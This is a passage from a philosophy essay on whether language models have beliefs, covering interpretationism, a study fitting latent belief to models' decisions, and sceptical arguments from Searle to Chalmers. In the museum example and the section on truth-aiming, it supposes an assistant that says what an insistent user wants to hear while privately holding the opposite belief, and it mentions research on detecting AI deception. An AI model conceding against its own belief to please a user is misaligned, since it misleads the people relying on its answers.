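Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In their formulation, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. This definition includes no requirement about consciousness or what the system is made of, but it leaves open how accurate the predictions must be.

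Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote this formulation in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and then measure how well such predictions work. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and desires to the system. A test therefore has to specify in advance how a belief should affect behaviour.

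Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on cases with one unknown yes-or-no fact. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Medicine.** The model read a profile of a person from a US health survey, with details such as age, blood pressure history and salt intake. The unknown fact was whether the person had chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, most of the players try to work out who the hidden werewolves are. The model read the transcript of a game between AI models, as one player would have seen it. The unknown fact was whether a certain other player was a werewolf.
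- **Social science.** The model read the materials from a survey experiment with two conditions. The unknown fact was whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

For every case, they gave each model sixteen prompts. In each one, they told the model to reason first and then answer.

| Type of prompt | Number | Example from the medical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Estimate the probability that this patient has the disease. |
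| Multiple choice about likelihood | 2 | Is it very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, and so on? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient have a screening test? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3%. |
| Bet | 4 | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not. |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm. |

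If a model has a belief about a patient, a single number should account for its answers to all sixteen prompts. Smolin and Wilder call this hidden number *z*. It lies between 0 and 1 and represents how strongly the model believes that the patient has the disease. They link it to each yes-or-no decision by the formula

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

The subscript *j* identifies the prompt. *a*ⱼ = 1 means the model answers yes to that prompt, for example by recommending the test, and Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) is the probability of that answer when the model's degree of belief is *z*. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It is 0 when *p* is one half, positive above that and negative below. αⱼ represents the model's general tendency to answer yes to prompt *j*, and βⱼ represents how sharply its answer depends on *z*.

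βⱼ has to be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill can only make the model more likely to recommend the test. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the right-hand side of the formula is 0, which happens when logit(*z*) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. This value of *z* is its decision threshold.

Suppose a model's threshold is one third and its degree of belief is 0.4. If βⱼ is 1, it recommends the test only 57% of the time, which is close to chance. If βⱼ is 5, it does so 81% of the time, and if βⱼ is 20, almost always. The higher βⱼ is, the more closely the model's behaviour depends on its belief, and at high values the model behaves as if it were following a rule about when to act.

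Smolin and Wilder assume that the numerical probabilities the model reports vary around an average of *z*. This puts *z* on the ordinary scale of probability.

They chose such simple formulas because, if the link between *z* and behaviour could take any shape, one number could encode any behaviour, much as one very long decimal could encode a whole library. They also tried a second hidden number and more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

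### The same decision in three forms

Each threshold is matched with a bet and a cost, so someone who cares only about the average result should give the same answer to all three versions of a decision. The table shows the answers for two degrees of belief.

| Prompt | Belief of 0.4 | Belief of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3%. | 0.4 is above the threshold, so screen. | 0.3 is below it, so don't screen. |
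| Win 2 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not. | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so accept. | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so decline. |
| A missed case costs 2, a false alarm 1. | Not screening costs 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average and screening costs 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so screen. | Not screening costs 0.6 and screening costs 0.7, so don't screen. |

More generally, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking when *r* · *z* is greater than 1 − *z*, that is, when *z* is greater than 1 / (*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder set *r* at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

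These sets show whether a model responds to the decision itself or to its wording. If a model gives a probability of 40%, agrees to screen at a threshold of 33.3%, and then turns down the bet, something other than its belief and the stated payoffs is affecting its choice. The choice may still be rational. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain why a model is more cautious about bets.

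### How well one number predicted the answers

Smolin and Wilder used most of the cases to estimate each model's αⱼ and βⱼ. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood.

Their main measure is *concordance*, which is how often the predictions correctly order two patients to whom the model responded differently. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and *z* accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse. Their choices tended to follow *z*, but only weakly and with a lot of noise, whereas the most capable models came close to a rule of acting whenever *z* passed a fixed threshold.

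The formula also predicted kinds of decision and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. They could fit it to thresholds and costs and then predict bets, or fit it to two domains and predict the third. For the strongest models, the predictions remained highly accurate even when both the kind of decision and the domain were new, but for weaker models accuracy dropped considerably. A weak model may have something like a belief about a patient, but an observer has to learn separately how that belief will affect the model's decisions in each setting.

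Smolin and Wilder then tried inferring *z* from the stated probability alone. In the best models, this gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that they got by using all the other answers. As an invented example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, since chance is 0.50. Asking a strong model how likely something is therefore seems to be a good way to predict what it will do about it, at least in decisions like these. In weak models, the stated probability predicted decisions much less well.

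The strongest models also came closest to the thresholds they were told to use. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief but not store them as probabilities, so that each kind of prompt converts the same underlying state into an answer on a slightly different scale. The speaker in Jessica's seminar dialogue points out that people are inconsistent in similar ways.

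Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the decisions depended on anything *z* had missed. If a model's decisions picked out sick patients better than *z* did, the model would have to be using information that its supposed belief left out. They found little sign of this in the most capable models.

The method may overstate the weaker models' results, because Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all sixteen prompts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that was only 63% of the Werewolf cases. The two GPT-5.6 models lost almost no cases, so the filter can't explain their good results.

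### From having a belief to changing one

These experiments concern single decisions, with nobody arguing against the model's answer, so they show little about whether an argument can change its mind. But the same method could separate cases that look alike in a conversation. (Smolin and Wilder did find that a model's own reasoning can shift its beliefs within one instance.)

Suppose the assistant's degree of belief that the museum opens on Mondays is initially 0.1. It says "closed" and advises against a bet that would win two euros if the museum is open and lose one if it isn't. After reading the notice, it says "open", puts the probability at about 67%, recommends the bet, and agrees that a visit is worthwhile if the chance of getting in is at least one third. A single shift in *z* explains all these changes, so an interpretationist has good reason to say that the assistant's belief has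 changed.

Now suppose the traveller only insists. The assistant says the museum is open and schedules the visit, but still puts the probability that it is open at 10% and still advises against the bet. If we assumed its belief had changed, we would predict the schedule correctly but get the probability and the advice wrong. A better interpretation is that the assistant still believes the museum is closed and has conceded to please the traveller.

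The hardest case is when insistence alone moves every answer together. An interpretationist could then say that the assistant's belief had changed, since one number would again predict everything it did. But to be convinced, the assistant must also base its new belief on reasons. The traveller's irritation is hardly evidence about opening hours, so we couldn't have predicted this change by treating the assistant as fully rational. To explain it, we would have to suppose either that the assistant took the insistence as a sign that the traveller knew something, or that it was irrational in this respect. On the first interpretation it was convinced, though by a poor reason. We could test that interpretation by having the traveller admit to never having been near the museum and seeing whether *z* falls.

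### Is the account too generous?

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many systems. From the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to search the flat for dust. DeVita accepts that such descriptions may explain the behaviour but thinks they can still be false of the machine.

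Smolin and Wilder's test doesn't remove this worry. A kidney-risk calculator could work out a probability from a patient's profile and then apply whatever threshold, bet or cost it receives. That probability would perfectly predict all its decisions about the patient, yet few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill. Under Bennett's condition, it doesn't count as having a belief, because one short formula covers everything it does. The calculator also handles only kidney risk, whereas the strong language models kept to the same pattern in three unrelated domains without anyone having written them a formula for it.

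But suppose researchers found a single circuit in a language model that computed *z* and controlled all sixteen answers. A representationalist would probably say that they had found the belief. Bennett's condition, applied strictly, would count the discovery against the model's having one, because a single mechanism would control all the answers. It therefore seems better to treat variety as a matter of degree. The more kinds of evidence a system can use, and the more kinds of action its supposed belief can guide, the more we gain by attributing the belief. By that standard, we gain far more by attributing beliefs to a capable language model than to a thermostat, whose behaviour leaves very little to explain.

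### Prediction and possession

DeVita's second complaint is that an accurate prediction doesn't show that a system *has* what we attribute to it. Deep Blue may just be processing data about positions even when its opponents describe it as pondering its next move.

Dennett replies to this kind of objection by imagining a Martian who knows enough physics to predict everything that people do from the movements of particles. A human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss home for dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but has no idea how the human managed it with so little information. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces Dennett's conclusion that the human's success would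 seem "marvelous and inexplicable" to anyone without the intentional strategy. The husband might take another road or stop at a different shop and still arrive with the wine, so there is a real pattern in what people do that someone who describes only the particles misses.

This is a good answer to the charge that Deep Blue is *only* processing data, because a true description at one level doesn't rule out a true description at another.

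The reply is weaker against someone who accepts that the pattern is real but denies that it is enough for belief. The answers of Block's conversation machine also form a real pattern, and the easiest way to predict them is to treat the machine as a sensible person. An interpretationist has to either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a requirement about how a system produces its behaviour, in which case behaviour alone would no longer be enough for belief.

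DeVita prefers neutral vocabulary and suggests saying that a model has a "B-state" when it produces an answer from its stored information together with an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder measured something close to this. (Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" is also meant to keep the predictions without the commitment to literal belief.) The name "B-state" would avoid suggesting that a model has feelings or a brain like ours, and the state would be just as useful for predicting what the model will do.

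Smolin and Wilder take no side. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief, and they claim only that "belief" is a useful description of how highly capable models behave. If Goldstein and Lederman's formulation is right, that claim comes close to refuting premise 2, because having beliefs just is being usefully described in this way. Someone who rejects the formulation needs to say what else a believer must have.

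## Reasons to deny that language models believe, and the replies

Sceptics have suggested that belief requires something language models lack, such as consciousness, contact with the world, a grasp of what it is to be wrong, or the aim of getting things right. Others think a plain description of how the models work is enough to rule out belief. If any of these sceptics is right, premise 2 is true and language models believe nothing.

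Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Each sceptic claims that belief requires some feature that ChatGPT lacks. One can reply either that belief doesn't require the feature or that ChatGPT has it. Cappelen and Dever's favourite answer reverses the sceptic's argument: since ChatGPT answers questions and therefore has beliefs, it must have whatever belief requires. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that ChatGPT literally answers questions. Cappelen and Dever admit that many readers will find this answer unsatisfying, so they add replies that don't depend on it.

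The sceptics' arguments also differ in how much they would rule out. One might show only that "belief" is the wrong word for what happens in the assistant when it reads the museum's notice. Another might show that the assistant doesn't respond to the notice as a reason at all, in which case even "functional belief" would be too generous.

### Searle's room and the need for consciousness

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with an instruction book in English. People pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the book prescribes, and passes it back. His answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's conclusion that no computer can understand Chinese just by running the right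 program, because no computer has anything the man lacks.

Searle's target, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, was "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He had no objection to using computers to simulate thinking, as they simulate the weather. In a passage from 1992 that Shaffer (2009) quotes, he applied the same reasoning to minds in general. For belief, it goes like this:

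1. Beliefs have intrinsic content, which means that they are about something in their own right.
2. A program handles symbols purely by their form, and this can't give them intrinsic content.
3. So no machine has beliefs just because it runs a program.

Searle explained "intrinsic" with three examples about thirst. If he says he is thirsty, he reports a real desire to drink. If he says his lawn is thirsty, he is speaking figuratively. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its content is derived from theirs. On Searle's view, a chatbot's words get their content from people in the same way.

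The best-known reply to the Chinese room is that the man is one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Cappelen and Dever think we should ignore the thought experiment, because hundreds of millions of people have talked with ChatGPT and taken it to understand them, and their judgement outweighs a few philosophers' reactions to a strange story. But those people are judging from the conversation, and Searle stipulates that the conversation in his room is just as good, so the number of users is little evidence against him.

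Cappelen and Dever have a better reply to the claim about intrinsic content. When Alex thinks to herself that quarks come in three colours, her thought has that content because the sentence already had it. She became able to think about quarks by learning that part of the language. Even her perceptual beliefs get their content from something outside her, since evolution shaped her senses to represent certain things. If states with derived content can't be beliefs, then many human beliefs aren't beliefs either. Searle said that by "intrinsic" he meant the real thing, as opposed to mere appearance and to things like sentences and pictures. Cappelen and Dever see no principled reason to group a model's states, but not ours, with sentences and pictures.

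Some philosophers think that language models lack beliefs because they lack consciousness. Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* hold that all real content comes from conscious experience. Searle held a related view, that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. On his view, the sleeping guard still has beliefs because they could become conscious, but a system that could never have experiences would have no beliefs, whatever its states did.

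In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) agree that we should be cautious about attributing consciousness to language models, because a model trained on vast numbers of human descriptions of experience would probably describe experiences whether or not it had any. But Grzankowski and colleagues think belief requires much less. They use "F-belief" for an internal state that meets Fodor's conditions by having the right content and causal role, and suggest that a model could have F-beliefs even if human belief involves more, such as self-awareness or emotion. We already credit animals with beliefs without assuming they are exactly like ours.

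One could object that this makes the claim trivial, since anyone can define "belief" so that language models have it. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that Fodor's conditions aren't arbitrary, because they pick out a real, if lean, kind of mental state. A defender of phenomenal intentionality would deny that the state is mental at all, and calling it lean doesn't answer that. Still, the burden is at least shared. Anyone who makes consciousness a condition of belief has to explain why a state that does all of belief's work in reasoning and action should fail to count. (For Schwitzgebel, such a state could make a model an in-between believer at best.)

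A requirement of consciousness casts more doubt on whether an assistant has "beliefs" than on whether reasons can move it. An assistant with no experiences could still change its plan because of the notice. Searle's point about content goes further, because a system whose symbols mean nothing to it never understands the notice as meaning anything. Even so, with a good enough instruction book, the man in Searle's Chinese room would write the Chinese for "open" after a museum's notice and the Chinese for "closed" after a string of complaints. His answers would depend on evidence and not on pressure, though he wouldn't know it.

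### Finding things out about the world

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist at Imperial College London, gave a different argument just after ChatGPT appeared. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares Bob, who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple chatbot that gives the same answer. If someone challenges Bob, he can look at a map, ask an expert or think it through. The chatbot can only produce more text. We can set out the argument as follows:

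1. Nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them appropriately on evidence from the world.
2. A language model receives only text and has no means of checking that text against anything else.
3. So a language model has no beliefs about the world.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two people on separate islands who talk by undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what each will say, though it has never seen the things they talk about. Then one of the people invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus could only imitate talk about catapults, because it can't connect the word to anything.

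Cappelen and Dever object that people don't need to recognise a thing to talk about it. We can discuss Plato, who died long ago, and mountains in China that we have never visited. A chain of other speakers connects us to them, and a model's training text connects it to them in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representation doesn't need direct contact. A barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading; a drop in air pressure causes both.

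They also describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on colour words. The researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples that matched names for reddish shades with amounts of red, green and blue light. It could then match names for bluish shades as well. It had apparently learned from text how colours relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect the whole set of colours to amounts of light. The octopus could evidently learn more from the cable than Bender and Koller allow, though the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 knew what blue looks like.

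As for updating, Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that someone had drawn a marble at random. It put the chance of red at 99.9%. When they said the drawn marble was small, it lowered the chance to zero. They count this as updating on evidence, because being told something is one way of finding it out. They also point out that many people update badly and still have beliefs.

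A sceptic can reply that a person can check what others say by looking, while a chatbot has to rely on what people tell it. Cappelen and Dever answer that one can check testimony against more testimony. That is a fair point about a system with many informants, but an assistant without a search tool has no one else to ask if it suspects that the traveller is wrong about Monday opening.

Much of this no longer applies to assistants that can search. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that he never meant to say that language models can't have beliefs. When he says that they don't "literally" believe, he means that the word isn't always appropriate for them where we would use it for a person. He describes a series of systems for which it becomes gradually more appropriate. The network by itself only assigns probabilities to tokens. A chatbot built on it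 at least behaves in some way, but if we ask it whether the pot over there is full of water, it can't look. The word is more appropriate for systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and still more so for robots.

Shanahan thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally when someone finds something out by engaging with the world and then speaks and acts differently. An assistant that opens the museum's website, finds the notice and rearranges Monday does something quite like this. So does a coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and rewrites the program. In 2022 Shanahan warned that a system could say a picture showed a dog because there was a kennel in the background. But a system that can ask for another photograph, or move a camera around the kennel, can catch that mistake.

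As Goldstein and Levinstein present it, Grace Helton's argument about updating is that you believe something only if you ought to change your mind when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that you ought to do only what you can do. Most systems might seem unable to change their minds, and so to lack beliefs, because their weights still don't change when they find something out. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a conversation. In one experiment, GPT-2 got better at a task with each example in its prompt, much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would.

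However, they accept that the information stored in a model's weights might fail Helton's test even if the states the model forms during a conversation pass. If so, the assistant's stored "closed on Mondays" would not be a belief, while the "open" it reached by reading the notice could be one. This would count against the view that models get beliefs from training but none from conversation.

Unlike failing the consciousness requirement, failing Shanahan's condition would rule out being moved by reasons, since a system that can't update on evidence can't be moved by it. But a system that finds the notice and revises its plan because of the notice's contents has met a large part of the condition. Experiments can test how reliably models do this when a user presses them not to.

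### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, put forward an argument about words that would also affect belief:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
3. So what language models produce is meaningless.

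Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with a speaker called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She means the animal, but everyone else can see that a cricket bat is stuck there and assumes she is talking about that. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to fix the meaning even though nobody else would guess it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could mean many things in different languages. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, for example, but in Britain it can also mean the trunk of a car.

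The intentions needn't be deliberate. Sita has an *implicit* intention to speak about the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models lack even implicit intentions. The software that prepares text for a model splits it into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, and gives "bat" the same number whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, without any indication of which it is processing. Sita draws on memories of the subway when she explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, while a model calculates which tokens are likely to follow.

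They compare a model's answer to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. We give the trail a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call this *ersatz meaning* and think it explains why the models are so useful. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and the answer contains "bat", we take the word to refer to the animal, because the answer is then relevant and true.

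Goldstein and Levinstein's account of how the network works seriously weakens the claim about "bat". The network starts with the same list of numbers for a word wherever the word occurs, but every layer then updates the list using the text that came before. The numbers for "bat" can therefore differ between a conversation about caves and one about cricket, so the model may have distinguished the two meanings by the time it chooses its next token. If an implicit intention is a link from an internal representation to what one says, the tokens no longer give us a reason to think that a model couldn't have one, though this doesn't prove that the model intends to speak about the animal.

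Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar example against Cappelen and Dever's 2021 proposal that a name in a system's output refers to the main source of the information the system associates with that name. They argue that, on this proposal, if most of the training text containing "Muhammad" were about a famous boxer, a model telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. But a network that uses the surrounding text needn't treat the customer and the boxer as the same person.

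Even if the outputs are meaningless, premise 2 doesn't follow. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French reading French sentences aloud. This person may mean nothing by the sounds but still has beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's further claim that a model has no states about anything except tokens would support premise 2. It would also rule out being moved by reasons, because the notice would influence the assistant without the assistant taking in its content. But the claim is hard to reconcile with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

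### Knowing that one could be wrong

Davidson's stricter requirement, that a believer needs the concept of belief, comes from his essays "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Applied to language models, it gives this argument:

1. To believe something, one has to understand that one could be mistaken.
2. To understand this, one needs the concept of belief, because being mistaken is believing something false.
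3. A language model doesn't have the concept of belief.
4. So a language model believes nothing.

Davidson illustrated this with surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson argued that to be surprised, the person has to notice that his belief has changed, which requires a thought about his own beliefs. Davidson thought only a creature with language could have such thoughts.

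Animals are the obvious test case. Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson accepts that talking this way is helpful, just as it might be helpful to say that a heat-seeking missile wants to hit a plane, but he denies that the dog literally believes anything.

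Small children are a harder case for Davidson. In the standard test of whether a child understands false belief, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. Children under about four usually say Sally will look in the box. (Some researchers report signs of an earlier understanding in babies' eye movements, but others have had trouble repeating these results.) If having beliefs requires the understanding this test measures, many three-year-olds have no beliefs about where their own toys are. Giving up Davidson's requirement is much easier than accepting this.

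A weaker requirement would keep the plausible part of Davidson's argument. A believer may need to be able to *correct* mistakes, without having to think of them as mistakes. If the dog catches the cat's scent from the maple and goes over to bark there, it has corrected a mistake in response to evidence, although it presumably has no concept of evidence. So Davidson's argument gives us no reason to deny that a creature without the concept of belief can respond to reasons, at least in this simple way.

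Language models also seem better placed than dogs and toddlers to meet the original requirement. They can explain why Sally will look in the wrong place and discuss theories of truth. Cappelen and Dever point out that on a popular theory, having the concept of truth takes little more than recognising that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. But Grzankowski and colleagues report that small changes to stories like Sally's have led models to answer wrongly, so explaining one story fluently is not enough to show that a model meets the requirement. A follower of Davidson could also insist that a creature grasps error only by comparing its own responses to shared objects with someone else's. The model's underlying problem would then be its lack of contact with the world, as in Shanahan's argument.

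Davidson's requirement may be more plausible for being convinced than for believing. The traveller who reads the notice changes her opinion about Mondays, but she also realises that her old opinion was wrong and could say what showed her this. If being convinced by an argument always involves this kind of realisation, then the dog can't be convinced by one.

### Prediction, approval and truth

Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that beliefs aim at truth, and that this is why nobody can decide to believe something for a reward. A person can't regard a thought as their belief while knowing that they would have adopted it whether it was true or false. David Velleman developed the idea in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000) to distinguish belief from imagining and assuming. All three involve treating a proposition as true, but only belief involves doing so with the aim of being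 right about whether it is true. Velleman added that this aim needn't be the person's own, since it can belong to the processes that form and revise their beliefs.

A sceptic can apply this to language models:

1. A state is a belief only if it, or the process that produces it, aims at truth.
2. Training gives a language model the aim of predicting text, or of pleasing the people who rate its answers.
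3. So none of its states is a belief.

The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, says that the standard for models' outputs is plausibility, not truth. Shanahan shows how ratings can change a model's answer by teaching it what raters like, without teaching it anything new about the subject. In his example, half the country adores a politician called Boris Frump and the other half loathes him. Before posttraining, a model asked to complete "Boris Frump is a" is equally likely to produce a compliment or an insult. If the developer tells its raters to prefer neutral answers, the trained model might instead produce "well-known politician".

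Cappelen and Dever reply that a thing can acquire an aim from its history. The heart has the aim of pumping blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so. Training likewise preserves the weights that score well. Most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say something true, so, they argue, a network that has learned to write as they do has acquired the aim of telling the truth. But pretraining rewarded predicting all of the text, including the novels, the lies and the honest mistakes. A network trained this way should continue a flat-Earth pamphlet with more flat-Earth claims. This history therefore seems to give the network the aim of writing what the author would have written, whether or not it is true.

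Goldstein and Levinstein have a stronger answer. Representing physics correctly helps a model predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training can favour states that track the truth as a means to prediction. Evolution similarly favoured eyes because they helped our ancestors survive, and they helped because they were mostly accurate. Nobody concludes from this that we don't really believe there is a bus when we see one. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check, which rewards correct answers more directly.

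This reply applies to the model's internal states, but its outputs may have another aim. Like Omar when Nora threatens him, a model trained to please could have a state that tracks the museum's opening hours and still habitually say what the traveller wants to hear.

If the sceptic were right that nothing in the model aims at truth, much more than the word "belief" would be in doubt. The notice would influence the assistant only by making "open" a more likely or more welcome answer, just as the traveller's irritation does, so versions (a) and (b) of the museum example would not differ in kind. General facts about training can't settle whether the sceptic is right, because the same training could produce a model that tracks the evidence or one that tracks only the user.

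### Whether prediction is all there is

The most common argument against belief in language models appeals directly to their mechanism:

1. We can explain everything that a language model outputs as the prediction of the next token.
2. If we can explain its outputs that way, we have no reason to suppose that it has beliefs as well.
3. So we have no reason to suppose that it has beliefs.

Shanahan supported a similar view with a nursery rhyme. Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing *that* twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. Likewise, knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. That is right, but it shows only that these are different things to know, and a system could know both. Shanahan has since said he regrets wording that suggested models are *just* next-token predictors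 and so can't have beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer "it is just an X" from "it is an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he isn't just that, and a hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed cotton and linen but is still worth a hundred dollars.

Grzankowski and colleagues say the sceptic must show both that the explanation by prediction competes with the explanation by belief, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that it is the better explanation. They doubt that the two compete, any more than explaining people's behaviour by their neurons competes with explaining it by their beliefs. The explanation by prediction is simpler, but it gives us almost no idea what to expect, because whatever the assistant writes about the museum, we can say afterwards that it predicted those tokens. If we instead suppose that it believes the museum is open, we can predict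 its plans.

They accept that the explanations do compete in some cases. If a model says that it is in pain, its training on countless human descriptions of pain may be enough to explain why. A correct answer to a new problem is different, because the model must have arrived at it somehow, and "next-token prediction" doesn't explain how.

Language models sometimes reach their answers in a shallow way. In one riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when the story made clear that the mother had died. But people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" often answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's, because they match the question to a familiar one. We don't infer from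 this that they can't reason or that they have no beliefs about Noah.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first the network got every training problem right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training problems, it had learned a general method and did well on new ones too. It then lost the parts that had stored the memorised answers. The network was predicting the next token throughout, so describing it as a next-token predictor doesn't show when it began to work out its answers. Describing the assistant that way doesn't show whether it wrote "open" because of the notice or because the traveller had lost patience.

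## Acting as if one believed

People who doubt that language models believe anything often say that the models only act as if they did. There are different ways to act as if one believed something. A lawyer may argue that her client is innocent without believing it, a child may refuse to step on the "lava" without believing the floor is lava, and a visitor may tremble on a glass walkway without believing she is in danger. An assistant that puts the museum in Monday's plan could resemble any of them.

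### Quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers (2026) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that language models are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a *quasi-belief* that P if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as that of a system that believes P. For example, when a model helps someone with a puzzle, we naturally interpret it as wanting to help and believing it has found the solution.

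Interpretationists define belief itself in this way. Chalmers uses the same definition only to give a new word its meaning, because most philosophers doubt that being interpretable as a believer is enough for belief. He can therefore say that a model quasi-believes P, explain what it does next on that basis, and take no position on whether it really believes P. (Schwitzgebel's belief\* also leaves consciousness open, but he spells out the pattern of dispositions it requires.)

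The term "quasi-belief" can save a lot of arguing. A programmer may want to know whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux or Windows, and someone who doubts that models have beliefs can still help find out which the model quasi-believes. Other substitutes for "belief" have been less successful. When the speaker in Jessica's seminar dialogue tries "risk representations", the audience objects that models don't feel things.

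Chalmers admits that even very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. We can interpret a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as believing that the apartment has the shape shown on its map and as wanting to travel across it, without supposing that it has a mind. Some critics think the term therefore applies too widely to be interesting. By the same standard, they say, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which mostly turned people's statements back into questions, quasi-wanted to know more about them. A term that covers both ELIZA and a current model does leave open what the model has, but Chalmers doesn't offer it as an answer to that question. Because the term applies so widely, though, a new quasi-belief doesn't show that a system has been convinced. A Roomba gains one when it bumps into a chair and updates its map, without being convinced of anything.

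Another worry is that "quasi" will come to mean "not real". Leaving aside whether a model really believes something is different from claiming that it only quasi-believes it, which denies the belief and needs an argument. Chalmers is leaving the question aside, as the words "at least" in his claim show. The museum guard believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, and by Chalmers's definition he also quasi-believes it.

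Critics also complain that quasi-beliefs are unstable. A model told to play a villain may immediately express the opposite of what it seemed to think, and attributing a belief that one sentence can reverse may not tell us much. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar problem for researchers who want to catch models lying. What a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. Chalmers replies that models are consistent enough on many subjects for us to interpret them, and that they lack quasi-beliefs where they are too inconsistent.

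In the villain case, however, an interpreter who has seen the user's instruction shouldn't conclude that the model has new beliefs, just as a theatregoer shouldn't conclude that an actor does. An appropriate method of interpretation has to distinguish believing something from other ways of treating it as true.

### Accepting without believing

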